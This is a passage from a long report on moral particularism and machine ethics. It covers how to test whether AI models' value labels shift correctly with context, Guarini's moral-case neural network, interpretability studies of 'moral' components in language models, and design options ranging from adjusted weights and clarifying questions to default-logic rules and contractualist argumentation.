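| The other person always keeps promises | For | 19 | – | – | 1 |
| The other person wouldn't much mind | For | 17 | – | – | 3 |
| Keeping it means leaving someone in need | For | 13 | – | – | 7 |
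| Irrelevant detail | For | 19 | – | – | 1 |
| Total | | 94 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The model is right in 94 of 120 comparisons, or 78%. It catches 26 of the 40 flips (65%) and makes false flips in 12 of the 80 cases where the label should stay the same (15%). The table below compares it with two models that pay no attention to the story:

| Model | Correct overall | Flips caught | Labels kept | Average of the last two |
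|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 78% | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| Always answers "for" | 67% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers "neither" after any edit | 33% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The model that always answers "for" gets a misleadingly high overall score, because two-thirds of the edits should change nothing. Both inattentive models get 50% on the average in the last column. A stricter score would credit a promise only if the model gets all six edits right, as ETHICS appears to do with its groups of four. If the mistakes in the example were independent, the model would pass about 0.78⁶ ≈ 23% of the promises, or roughly 5 of the 20.

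The separate rows are more useful than any total. This model is usually right when a threat cancels the reason to keep a promise, but it is right in fewer than half of the cases in which the other person cancels the promise. It may be reacting to the word "threatened", which the tester can check by mentioning a threat that has nothing to do with the promise. The seven false flips in cases where someone is in need suggest a different fault. The model probably treated an outweighed reason as an absent one if it switched to "neither", but if it switched to "against", it may have labelled the value to match its overall verdict.

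With only 20 stories in each row, the difference between 19 and 17 means little. The one false flip after an irrelevant detail gives a rough estimate of how often labels change for no reason. Rerunning the base cases unedited would give another.

When a model is split nearly evenly between verdicts, almost any edit can flip its answer, so Sauter and Schirmer report both how often verdicts flipped and how many of the original dilemmas produced a near-even split. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 rarely had near-even splits but still flipped often, which is better evidence that they respond to context than the same number of flips from a model with many near-even splits. Edits that only strengthen or weaken a reason also need a numerical rating, because the label should stay the same while the rating changes.

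Factual flips belong in a separate table because a model with fixed valences could detect them all. That table would include the case where Ruth votes for Ann's film after promising Tom her vote, and the changes in Kaleido's labels for Leticia's kiss.

For the prize cases, the tester can report how the answers divide without marking any of them wrong. Suppose the model answers "for" in 11 of the 20 cases, "against" in 6 and "neither" in 3. The 11 match the atomist's view, and the 6 match the view of a particularist who thinks the promise makes the vote worse. The tester should then reword the same 20 stories and run them again. If many answers change sides, the model's judgments of these cases are too unstable to support either philosopher.

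## Finding what inside a model drives a verdict

A model can change its judgment correctly but for the wrong reason. For example, it may stop counting Ruth's promise in favour of her vote when Tom extorts the promise, but only because the story contains the word "threatened". Adding an unrelated threat to the story would reveal this, but testers can write such checks only for mistakes they have thought of. They can also examine what the model computes between reading a case and answering, and change parts of that computation to see whether the answer changes.

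### Dancy's suggestion

Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong if there are no general moral truths to learn. Dancy replied in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. During training, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network gives a wrong answer. The procedure follows rules, but none of them is about moral matters such as killing or promises.

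Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a network to classify moral cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes how it learned from 22 short cases. One in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved was labeled permissible, and one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money was labeled impermissible. The network then did fairly well on 38 new cases. But unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases, it could become biased against men or women. It might then correctly condemn Jack's killing for money, but partly because Jack was the killer.

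Guarini concluded that a network might classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was "more problematic". People often revise their moral views by the contrast case method. They compare two similar cases that they have judged differently and look for a difference that justifies the separate verdicts. If they find none, they change one verdict. The network judged one case at a time and had no step for comparing two.

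Judith Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion contains a famous comparison of this kind. You wake up in hospital connected to a violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Music lovers kidnapped you to save him. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and that pregnancy after rape is similar, because in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Some people at first accept disconnecting the violinist because they see it as letting him die, but reject abortion after rape because they see it as killing. They then notice the similarity and change their minds about the abortion. Guarini built a larger network to investigate how someone could find two cases similar while still judging them differently.

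### The Moral Case Classifier

In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini describes this network, the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. If Jill kills Jack to make money, the correct output is −1, for impermissible. If she kills him in self-defence and to protect innocent people, and many innocent lives are saved, the correct output is 1, for permissible.

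The network receives a case one phrase at a time, as a list of numbers fed into eight input units. A layer of 24 hidden units combines these numbers with its own previous values, stored in 24 context units, so that earlier phrases can affect how the network processes later ones. A single output unit then gives the verdict. Guarini could not get the network to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

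He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. At first he set the desired output to 0 until the case was complete. Training went much better when the network had to classify each case while still reading it, which he calls subcase training.

After the network reads a case, its hidden units hold 24 values, which can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. The network learned these positions while learning the verdicts, without being told which cases were alike. To see how the cases were arranged, Guarini used principal component analysis, which rotates the space so that the first axis follows the direction in which the cases differ most, the second follows the direction of the next largest difference, and so on. On the first axis, all the permissible cases lay on one side of zero and all the impermissible ones on the other.

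### Freedom from an imposed burden

Some of the cases imitate Thomson's pair. When Jill allows Jack to die and this frees her from an imposed burden, the correct answer is "permissible", but when she kills him with the same result, it is "impermissible". The training set had four cases of each kind and the test set had 33, all of which the network classified as intended.

These verdicts don't reveal what freedom contributes when Jill kills. It might count in favour of the killing and be outweighed. Or killing-for-freedom might count against the act as a single unit, with no separate contribution from either part. Guarini therefore tried two further inputs, shown in the last two rows:

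| Case | Network's verdict |
|---|---|
| Jill allows Jack to die, which frees her from an imposed burden | Permissible |
| Jill kills Jack, which frees her from an imposed burden | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack | Impermissible |
| Jill (blank) Jack, which frees her from an imposed burden | Permissible |

For the blank, he used a list of numbers that had not appeared in the network's training data. The results suggest that killing counts against an act and freedom counts in favour of it.

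Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, found further evidence in the network's hidden units. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, even though by one measure it lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

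That measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how spread out a group is. Suppose July days average 20°C in one town, with a standard deviation of 1°C, and 30°C in another, with a standard deviation of 5°C. A 24°C day is closer to the first town's average in degrees (4 versus 6), but it is 4 standard deviations from that average and only 1.2 from the second town's, so by this measure it fits the second town better.

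In Guarini's explanation, the network weighs the considerations twice. The weights leading into the hidden units give freedom more influence than killing, which places the case near the permissible ones. In the weights leading to the output unit, each consideration still counts in the same direction, but the strengths change so that killing outweighs freedom. This could explain how someone can condemn an act and still feel that it resembles acts they accept. Guarini suggests that a second system with access to the hidden units might use that resemblance to reconsider the verdict, as Thomson's readers do.

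Other patterns fit the same account. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end of the first axis, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. On the fifth axis, permissible cases scored high if they involved either freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives, and higher still if they involved both. This regularity would be hard to explain if each combination counted only as an indivisible whole.

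Each piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The network still processes the blank as an unfamiliar list of numbers, and a different list might have produced a different verdict. The network might also answer "permissible" to "Jill (blank) Jack" with no consequence attached, and then the last row of the table would not be evidence about freedom. A tester should try many blanks, with and without the burden. The bare killing may not have been entirely new to the network. Guarini never trained it directly on cases that stopped there, but subcase training may have taught it how to respond to "Jill kills Jack" as the start of a longer case.

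If the permissible cases are more spread out than the impermissible ones, an outlying case can be measured as nearer to them for that reason alone. Guarini points out that the two kinds of burden case are equal in number, but this doesn't rule out an effect of spread. One could test for that effect by measuring the distances for killings that free nobody from anything. If many of those were also nearer to the permissible cases, freedom would not be the explanation.

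### Whether features keep their direction

Guarini concludes that weak contributory standards describe the network well. On a weak standard, killing always counts against an act, but how much it counts can vary, whereas on a strong standard it always counts by the same amount. Fixed weights for killing and freedom would describe the network too simply, and a different rule for every combination would be unnecessarily complicated.

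He distinguishes three kinds of holism and argues against each:

- Ultra holism: only the whole case makes a contribution, and its parts make none.
- Extreme holism: parts contribute, but no part has a usual direction that carries over from one case to another.
- Moderate holism: parts have a usual, or default, direction, which the context can cancel or reverse.

The arrangement of the cases counts against ultra holism as a description of this network. Guarini argues that ultra holism can't explain how anyone judges a new case, because whatever they had learned about killing would apply only to the cases they learned it from.

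Dancy holds the moderate view, and the network gives little evidence against it. A moderate holist expects killing to count against an act unless something in the context prevents this. If nothing in Guarini's cases prevented it, killing would count against the act in every case, which is what he found. Guarini also allows background conditions to switch off a feature's contribution, provided the list of conditions is short enough to use in practical reasoning. He and Dancy therefore disagree mainly about whether such a list exists.

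Guarini uses contrast cases, rather than the network, to argue that killing still counts against an act even when the act is permissible. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In the first case, they can get out only by killing him. In the second, they can do so by wounding him gravely, and in the third, by asking him to make an effort to move. Even if all three acts are permissible, the first is morally much more like the second than the third. Guarini thinks this is because killing and wounding still count against the first two acts, while nothing counts against the third. If saving the others had reduced the contribution of killing to zero, the first case should resemble the third.

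A holist can agree about the cave and offer a different example. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts Dancy's case of a father who has to hurt his daughter to get a pin out of her heel. Dancy says the pain doesn't count against what the father does, even though a painless method would have been better had there been one. An opponent will reply that if so, the pain must count against the act. Guarini's method doesn't settle this, because people who disagree about whether the pain counts will probably also disagree about which painless act the father's resembles.

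The more serious limitation is that Guarini chose the training verdicts. If killing counts against the act throughout those verdicts, a network that learns them well will probably reproduce this, whether or not it is true of morality. To test whether the analysis can detect a factor that counts for an act in some cases and against it in others, one could train a similar network on verdicts that contain such a factor, such as a motive that makes killing worse but allowing someone to die better. If the analysis missed this, Guarini's result would mean little, but if it detected it, his result would at least be a real finding about the original network.

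Guarini acknowledges that the network is simple and his analysis preliminary. The network has 57 units and is given the morally relevant features as input. It couldn't detect that rape and slavery both violate autonomy unless someone added autonomy to that input. Even so, the analysis undermines one argument for particularism. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini had already questioned whether networks that classify moral cases support Dancy's position. A network can learn verdicts without being given a principle and still end up with regularities that a generalist would recognise.

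A network's verdict can also be influenced by irrelevant features such as the order in which it receives information. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared a network whose verdicts could depend on order with one whose verdicts couldn't. The first learned better and handled noisy input better, so a designer may have a good reason to use it despite this fault. A tester should therefore mention Tom's threat before the promise in one story and after it in another.

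### Moral content, judgment or the word "morally"

In a language model, no input unit stands for killing or freedom, so researchers first have to find the components that drive a verdict. Several researchers have labelled neurons or other components as moral because they respond differently to moral and immoral statements. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show why that difference isn't enough to justify the label. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" describes a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the next word could be responding to any of these.

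They studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, focusing on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Their prompts came in minimal pairs, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". They then used activation patching, which meant running the worse version again with a single head's output replaced by its output from the better version.

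Suppose, with made-up numbers, that comforting the child scores 0.6 and mocking the child scores −0.4. Copying one head's output from the comforting run into the mocking run raises the mocking score to −0.3, so the head has an effect of 0.1. If the effects of all the heads, ignoring their signs, add up to 0.5, this head's share is 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%.

Shares matter because raw effects are misleading. In one small model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly different effects on moral prompts and on neutral ones. But the neutral prompts also ended differently and used different answer words. Averaged over all heads, effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral prompts as on the neutral ones. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral prompts with non-moral judgments in the same format, this ratio fell to 1.03.

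They used 73 moral pairs to find the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral prompts. They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs, which five people had checked without knowing the intended categories. In 80 pairs, the two versions differed morally. In another 107, they differed in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. One prudence pair, for example, contrasted inspecting the tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. The other 40 pairs described things, such as a good or bad harvest. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally".

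If the ten heads were specific to morality, their share should have been larger on the moral pairs than on the pairs about other standards. Averaged across the models, their share on the moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs with the word "morally" and 0.90 times without it. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average, the preference for the better version of a moral pair typically fell by 23% with the word and 18% without it, compared with 28% and 21% for the other standards. On scenarios from ETHICS, disabling the same heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

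The heads contribute even when there is no act to judge. Without the word "morally", their share was the same for winning or losing a raffle as for judgments of conduct. They seem to help the models distinguish good from bad in general.

Other components did respond to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Patterns that had seemed moral were active when a prompt ended in "morally", even if the prompt was about a harvest after steady rain. When descriptions of things ended in the word, these patterns were 70 to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases, but they were almost inactive without it.

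The models still had information about the kind of standard involved. When asked what each phrase was a matter of, they favoured the same category as people did 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed or exchanged the internal direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11% and other judgments by less or not at all. Moral information therefore had some influence, but most of the influence that the researchers could trace came from the general machinery.

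For a value-conditioned model, this means that a label such as "honesty opposes the act" could come from components that would produce the same label for loyalty or good manners. Kaleido might have worked this way when it labelled seven different entries as opposing the theft of candy from a baby. Shared components aren't necessarily a fault, since they could receive different information about each value. But to count as an honesty detector, a component should do more than react differently to a lie and a true statement. Its reactions should differ less between a kept and a broken promise in the same format, and it should still distinguish lies from true statements when the word "honesty" is missing from the prompt.

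The experiment doesn't bear directly on holism, because its pairs mostly replace a good act with a bad one, whereas a particularist's cases keep a feature the same and change its context. The findings about the heads may also apply only to evaluative words. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", only six or seven of the 14 showed a larger effect from disabling the heads than from disabling any of 20 random sets.

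### When moral value affects other ratings

Shared components would do more harm if they caused one kind of evaluation to distort another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found such distortions in some language models. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the morality and grammar of the 68 sentences largely independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings.

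In some models, moral content affected the grammar ratings. Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with people's grammar ratings, but also 0.40 with people's moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about paying for clean water projects. Bad grammar barely affected the models' moral ratings, which had correlations of at least 0.91 with people's, so checking only the moral ratings would not have revealed the problem.

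Some models that rated grammar accurately misjudged prices. Cho and colleagues added an object to each scene, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.61 with retail prices and 0.46 with the morality of the action. For Qwen2.5 72B, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.57, so morality predicted its ratings as well as price did.

The price results are harder to interpret than the grammar results. Cho and colleagues say they asked the models to rate the economic value of each sentence, and a model could reasonably rate a water project above the watch in the background. They compared these ratings with shop prices, not people's answers, so people might also have read the question that way.

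They also intervened inside three of the models. They found a moral direction by subtracting the average internal state for harmful acts from the average for virtuous ones, then reversed each state's position along that direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, at the best layer, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and prices from 0.20 to 0.55, and grammar ratings improved too. The moral direction therefore influenced judgments it should not have affected. But removing the direction had not worked reliably, and reversing it is a cruder change, so the size of the improvement doesn't measure how much moral information had interfered.

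This matters for value labels because an entangled model could appear to make evaluative flips. A tester might conclude that honesty had changed from a reason for an action to a reason against it, when the model had only repeated its verdict.

### Testing a label for honesty

Tom's answer about the family in the cellar gives a way to check. He tells the truth or lies, either to a postman or to a Gestapo officer, and the tester asks how honest his answer is on a scale from −10 to 10. These ratings are invented:

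| Tom's answer | Unaffected by the verdict | Affected by the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Truth to the postman | 9 | 9 |
| Truth to the officer | 9 | 4 |
| Lie to the postman | −9 | −9 |
| Lie to the officer | −9 | −3 |

The honesty rating should depend only on whether Tom tells the truth. In the last column, disapproval of betraying the family lowers the rating of the truth, and approval of protecting them raises the rating of the lie. With access to the model's internals, the tester could use unrelated acts to find a moral direction, then weaken it. If the ratings for the postman and the officer then moved closer together, moral approval had probably been affecting them.

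The same intervention is less useful for the second question, whether honesty counts for or against Tom's answer, because that is a moral question and weakening the moral direction could spoil a good judgment. Here the tester can add an unrelated value, such as thrift. If the model labels thrift as also counting against telling the officer, it is probably copying its verdict. If it labels thrift irrelevant, rates both true answers as equally honest, and still labels honesty as counting against telling the officer, the honesty label is much better evidence of an evaluative flip.

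Patching could then help show what produced the flip. The tester would replace "postman" with "officer", copy the output of one head at a time between the two versions, and record the effect on the labels for honesty, loyalty and thrift. Heads that moved all three labels in the same direction would probably be carrying a general judgment of the act. Heads that moved only the honesty label would be better candidates for a judgment about honesty. Because a few of the hundreds of heads will seem specific to honesty by chance, the tester would have to find these candidates on one set of stories and confirm them on another, as Liga and colleagues did.

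## Choosing a design when reasons change with context

Ruth's bluff differs from her Saturday lie because Tom had agreed to play, so every design has to account for that agreement. A designer can let it change the score for honesty, have the system ask about it, or write a rule about it. The remaining option is to give the whole story to a language model and then ask which values mattered.

### Letting the scores change

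Kaleido takes the first approach. Nobody has to foresee the exception, but the verdict depends on whether its classifiers detect the card game, and users can't look up why honesty scored low.

A design can also let context change the weight of whole moral theories. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) start with the share of people who favour each theory and adjust it separately for each possible act. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either a room holding scarce insulin or a room where a patient lies unconscious. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade will last, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. Deontology, represented here by a rule about rescuing people in immediate danger, favours the patient.

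Suppose utilitarianism starts with a weight of 0.6 and the other theory with 0.4. For the left room, the method multiplies utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 because the forecast is unreliable. This gives weights of 0.06 and 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to add up to 1. For the right room, both theories are reliable, so the weights stay the same.

The shortage of computing power makes the robot's estimate less trustworthy but doesn't change how much the insulin matters. It resembles an attenuator because it reduces a theory's influence without being a reason for either act. A designer who combines adjustments for importance and uncertainty into one number can't tell whether a value scored low because it matters little here or because the system is unsure.

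Adjusting the weights separately for each act also has a strange consequence. In a second version of the example, the other theory is two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't:

| Theory | Weight, left room | Score, left room | Weight, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
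| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |

Both theories score the left room higher, but the weighted total is 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can overrule a unanimous preference in this way. They defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. In their account of admissions at Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university admitted women at a lower rate overall because more of them applied to competitive departments.

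The comparison seems to count against the method, because people usually conclude from the Berkeley figures that the overall rate is misleading and the departmental rates should be trusted. Rescaling also hides how poor the forecast is in the left room. Both theories depend on that forecast, so the method multiplies both weights by 0.1, and rescaling then restores them to 0.6 and 0.4, as if the forecast were sound.

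Kaleido has the same weakness when someone uses its totals to compare two acts, because it scores the relevance of each value separately for each act. An act could get the lower total even though every value favoured it. A designer can prevent this by using the same weights for every act in a situation.

### Fixed values and fresh precepts

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) keeps the list of values fixed but lets their meaning vary with the situation. It proposes an artificial moral assistant that helps people think through a moral choice without making it for them. The paper adopts what it calls a particularist framework because no precept such as "Do not lie" seems to hold everywhere. The assistant turns each value into a precept for the situation, then checks whether the likely consequences of each possible act satisfy or contradict that precept.

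Their test takes its values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that includes care, fairness and loyalty but not honesty. Fairness would therefore have to replace honesty in Ruth's case. For Saturday it might yield "Don't trick a friend out of the help he is counting on", which the lie contradicts. For Sunday it might yield "Play by the rules you both accepted", which the bluff satisfies even if the game is dull.

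A fixed list of values is consistent with the particularist claim that a plain feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, since a false statement can violate one precept and satisfy another. A value may also yield no precept in some situations, so it can drop out of a case as a disabled reason does. But the framework cannot represent Dancy's claim that a value can also count against an act, although Galatolo and colleagues cite him for their account of particularism. A precept states what a value requires in a given situation, so satisfying it can only count in an act's favour. Fairness might yield no precept for the man buying his friend a scarf, but it could never count against his even-handed check. The framework fits the view of McNaughton and Rawling, who accept that justice always favours an act, much better than it fits Dancy's. Galatolo and colleagues would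 let different cultures supply different lists, but each list would still be the same from case to case.

They tested 18 openly available models on scenarios written by versions of GPT-4o and annotated by people. Qwen 2.5-32B had the best overall score, 62.19 out of 100. When the models wrote their own reasoning, 17 of the 18 did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. For Qwen 2.5-32B, 70% of the derivations and 97% of the applications were acceptable. These percentages are rough because the automatic grader that produced them agreed with human annotators on only 75% of test items for each task. The models are also old by current standards, and none were trained to reason at length.

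Still, the bluff depends most on the weaker step, which is seeing that fairness requires something different in a card game. Once the assistant has the precept about playing by the rules, applying it is easy.

### Asking for the missing fact

If a user types only "I lied to my friend", no scoring method can recover the fact that the lie was part of a card game. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to ask for the missing context. Its components are several generations old, but the way it chooses questions is still instructive.

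The system learns to prefer questions whose possible answers would lead to different judgments. During training, one model writes a question about a situation. A second invents two answers, one that would strengthen the usual judgment and one that would weaken it. Another model merges each answer with the original description, and Delphi then gives each merged version a probability of being "bad", "ok" or "good". The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the larger the reward for the question.

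The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In bits, the result runs from 0 when the sets are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the question about Ruth is "What were you doing at the time?" Delphi might give "bad" 10% if the answer is "playing a bluffing game" and 90% if it is "arranging to help him move", with the rest on "ok" each time. The reward is then 0.53. If the question is "What day was it?", Delphi might give "bad" 80% for one answer and 70% for the other, and the reward is 0.01.

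Pyatkin and colleagues also collected questions from five crowdworkers about each of 6,425 situations. Two or more workers asked exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations, which suggests that there is rarely a single right question to ask.

Raters read the system's questions about 500 new situations, except the few questions that others had found irrelevant or uninformative. For each question, they tried to think of one answer that would support their own judgment and one that would reverse it. They succeeded for 44% of the system's questions, compared with 37% for a version that always asked a "why" question and 30 to 35% for the other alternatives. The training helped, but a designer could get much of the benefit by always asking "Why?"

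A weakness of the reward is that it depends on what changes Delphi's judgment, which is not always what should change it. If Delphi ignored consent, a question about consent would get no reward. One alternative to ClarifyDelphi wrote many questions and picked whichever changed Delphi's judgment most. The answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgment 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, yet people found its questions less useful.

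The reward also depends only on the verdict. Suppose Ruth tells Tom a harmless tall story at a party. The verdict might be "ok" whether or not Tom knew it was a story, but whether he knew determines if honesty counted against her. For a value-conditioned model, it would be better to reward questions whose answers change the label for honesty.

Asking questions has practical limits too. ClarifyDelphi stops after three because the merged description gets worse as more answers are added, although the first two questions usually bring out the most important facts. Once Ruth has answered that it was a bluffing game, another part of the system still has to work out how that affects honesty as a reason, so asking is best treated as an addition to one of the other designs.

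Szabo and Modgil would have the assistant and user discuss the weights too. In their example, an assistant planning Sally's holiday reminds her that she usually prefers hotels that are good value. She replies that the carbon footprint matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. In this report's terms, Sally has supplied an attenuator, with an explanation that the assistant could use again.

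### Rules that defeat other rules

A written rule can state explicitly how the agreement to play affects honesty. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) develops this idea with default logic, a formal logic for rules that hold unless something interferes. Each rule leads from a premise to a conclusion, and a fact is a reason for that conclusion if it is the premise of a rule that applies in the case.

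One reason can defeat another in two ways, the simpler of which is by having priority. *Reasons as Defaults*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's later book, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default lets us conclude from his being a Quaker that he is a pacifist, and another lets us conclude from his being a Republican that he isn't. If the first default has priority, it overrides the second, and we conclude only that he is a pacifist.

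The other way is exclusion, also called undercutting, in which one rule stops another from applying. In Dancy's example of the drug that makes blue things look red, "I have taken the drug" would exclude the rule that leads from "it looks red" to "it is red".

Ruth's case needs three rules:

1. If you know a statement is false, you ought not to make it.
2. If the rules of a game allow a move, you may make it.
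3. If a statement is a move in a bluffing game that everyone present has agreed to play, rule 1 doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a designer writes only rules 1 and 2 and gives rule 2 priority. The bluff passes, even in a dull game, because the verdict doesn't depend on a total. But the explanation is wrong, because rule 1 still gives Ruth a reason not to bluff. Adding rule 3 corrects the explanation by excluding that reason. Priority represents a reason as outweighed, while exclusion represents it as disabled, and a single total can't express this distinction.

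Horty applies his account of defaults to Dancy's argument for particularism. Like McKeever and Ridge's reading of Kant, his account lets reasons vary with context while the rules stay the same, but a computer can run it. Holton's "That's it" clause and Lance and Little's privileged conditions closely resemble Horty's defaults.

The hard part of using rules is writing the exceptions. Suppose Tom puts down his cards and asks whether Ruth has recovered from her illness, and she lies again. Her answer isn't a move in the game, so Rule 3 handles it correctly, but only if its author thought to include those words. Rules also differ in how many exceptions they need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to generic statements, some of which tolerate far more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is acceptable although most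 mosquitoes don't carry it, whereas "bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions. On his account, "pleasure is good" might have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong". A designer could start with the rules that need the fewest exceptions.

Some particularists use default reasons to answer the complaint that their view treats every consideration as equally fit to be a moral reason. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are either implausible or too weak to help. A designer can write rule 1 without settling this dispute.

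### Arguing on behalf of each person

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) combines defeasible rules with values. It starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the view that an act is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and only on grounds that anyone in the same position could use.

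In their example, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The smoker's concern for privacy has a strength of 3. The partner's concern for autonomy has a strength of 2, because knowing would allow better-informed choices. Both meet the threshold of 2 to be considered. One rule links the smoker's privacy to staying silent, and another links the partner's autonomy to telling. Since 3 is greater than 2, the assistant stays silent.

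Under a further rule, the privacy rule no longer applies if the smoker has consented to disclosure. Only the partner's argument would then remain, and the assistant would disclose the smoking. Consent is a disabler here because it removes the objection, which a fixed-weight model could only outweigh.

The framework compares arguments in pairs and never adds them up, so five relatives who each had a concern of strength 2 could not defeat the smoker's 3. This prevents the double counting that inflated Kaleido's verdict on cycling. It is less attractive when many people would each lose almost as much as the one person who objects.

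The framework can easily represent the bluff. Tom's interest in not being deceived supports a rule against false statements, and his agreement to play switches that rule off. If Ruth's enjoyment of the game has a strength of 2, it supports the bluff unopposed. But if the game is dull and her enjoyment falls to 1, it is below the threshold, so no argument is left on either side and the framework returns no verdict. The designer would have to add that an act is permissible when nobody has an objection to it, as a contractualist would expect.

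Unlike the artificial moral assistant, this framework could also represent an evaluative flip. A designer could write one rule in which honesty supports answering the postman and another in which it opposes answering the Gestapo officer. Someone would have to write both rules, though, and the framework can't discover values that nobody has given it. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people might exaggerate their concerns to win. They give a worked example but no experiment, so we don't know how well the framework would work in real households. They suggest that a language model could select the arguments relevant to a story, but the system would then depend again on a model's ability to identify what matters.

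### Judging first and naming values afterwards

A language model given the whole story needs no list and no rules. Stories about card games are common enough that a current model would very probably judge Ruth's bluff acceptable, whether or not the game is dull. The designer can then ask the model which values mattered, but nothing guarantees that the values it names produced the verdict. If the answer is that fun outweighed honesty, the user may have learned only what people tend to say about bluffing.

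Would it help to put the values first? Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tried several prompts on 12 open models and four sets of moral questions, one of them taken from *Value Kaleidoscope*. The gains are percentage points of accuracy over a prompt that asks only for a verdict:

| Prompt | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reason first, then answer | 3.6 |
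| Reason using Schwartz's ten basic values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explicit moral structure improves judgment, but asking for reasoning alone produced almost all of the gain from the prompt with values, and adding the values contributed only about 0.1 points. The most successful prompt supplied no values and told the model to work from basic premises. The comparison also favored the values, because the researchers had chosen the pairing used in that prompt with values as the best of 32 after testing all of them on two of the same models and the same four datasets.

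Choosing the values case by case sounds closer to what a particularist would recommend. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave models a menu of 37 moral theories, value systems and ways of reasoning, and had them select the ones that suited each situation before reasoning. This raised one model's average score by 0.81 points and lowered two others' by 0.46 and 3.46. In one case a model selected ten items but mentioned only two in its reasoning. After further training on reasoning that had reached the right answer, all three models beat their original scores, by 4.23, 3.02 and 0.63 points.

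That training rewarded correct answers, so it doesn't establish that the models now rely on the items they select. Neither study changed one fact at a time, as a contrast case does. A list of values in the prompt may still make an answer easier to read, but there is little evidence that it makes the answer better. Steering a model's internal sensitivity to context is not a substitute, because in Sauter and Schirmer's experiment it also changed verdicts when no fact gave a reason to change them.

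### Whether principles help or hinder

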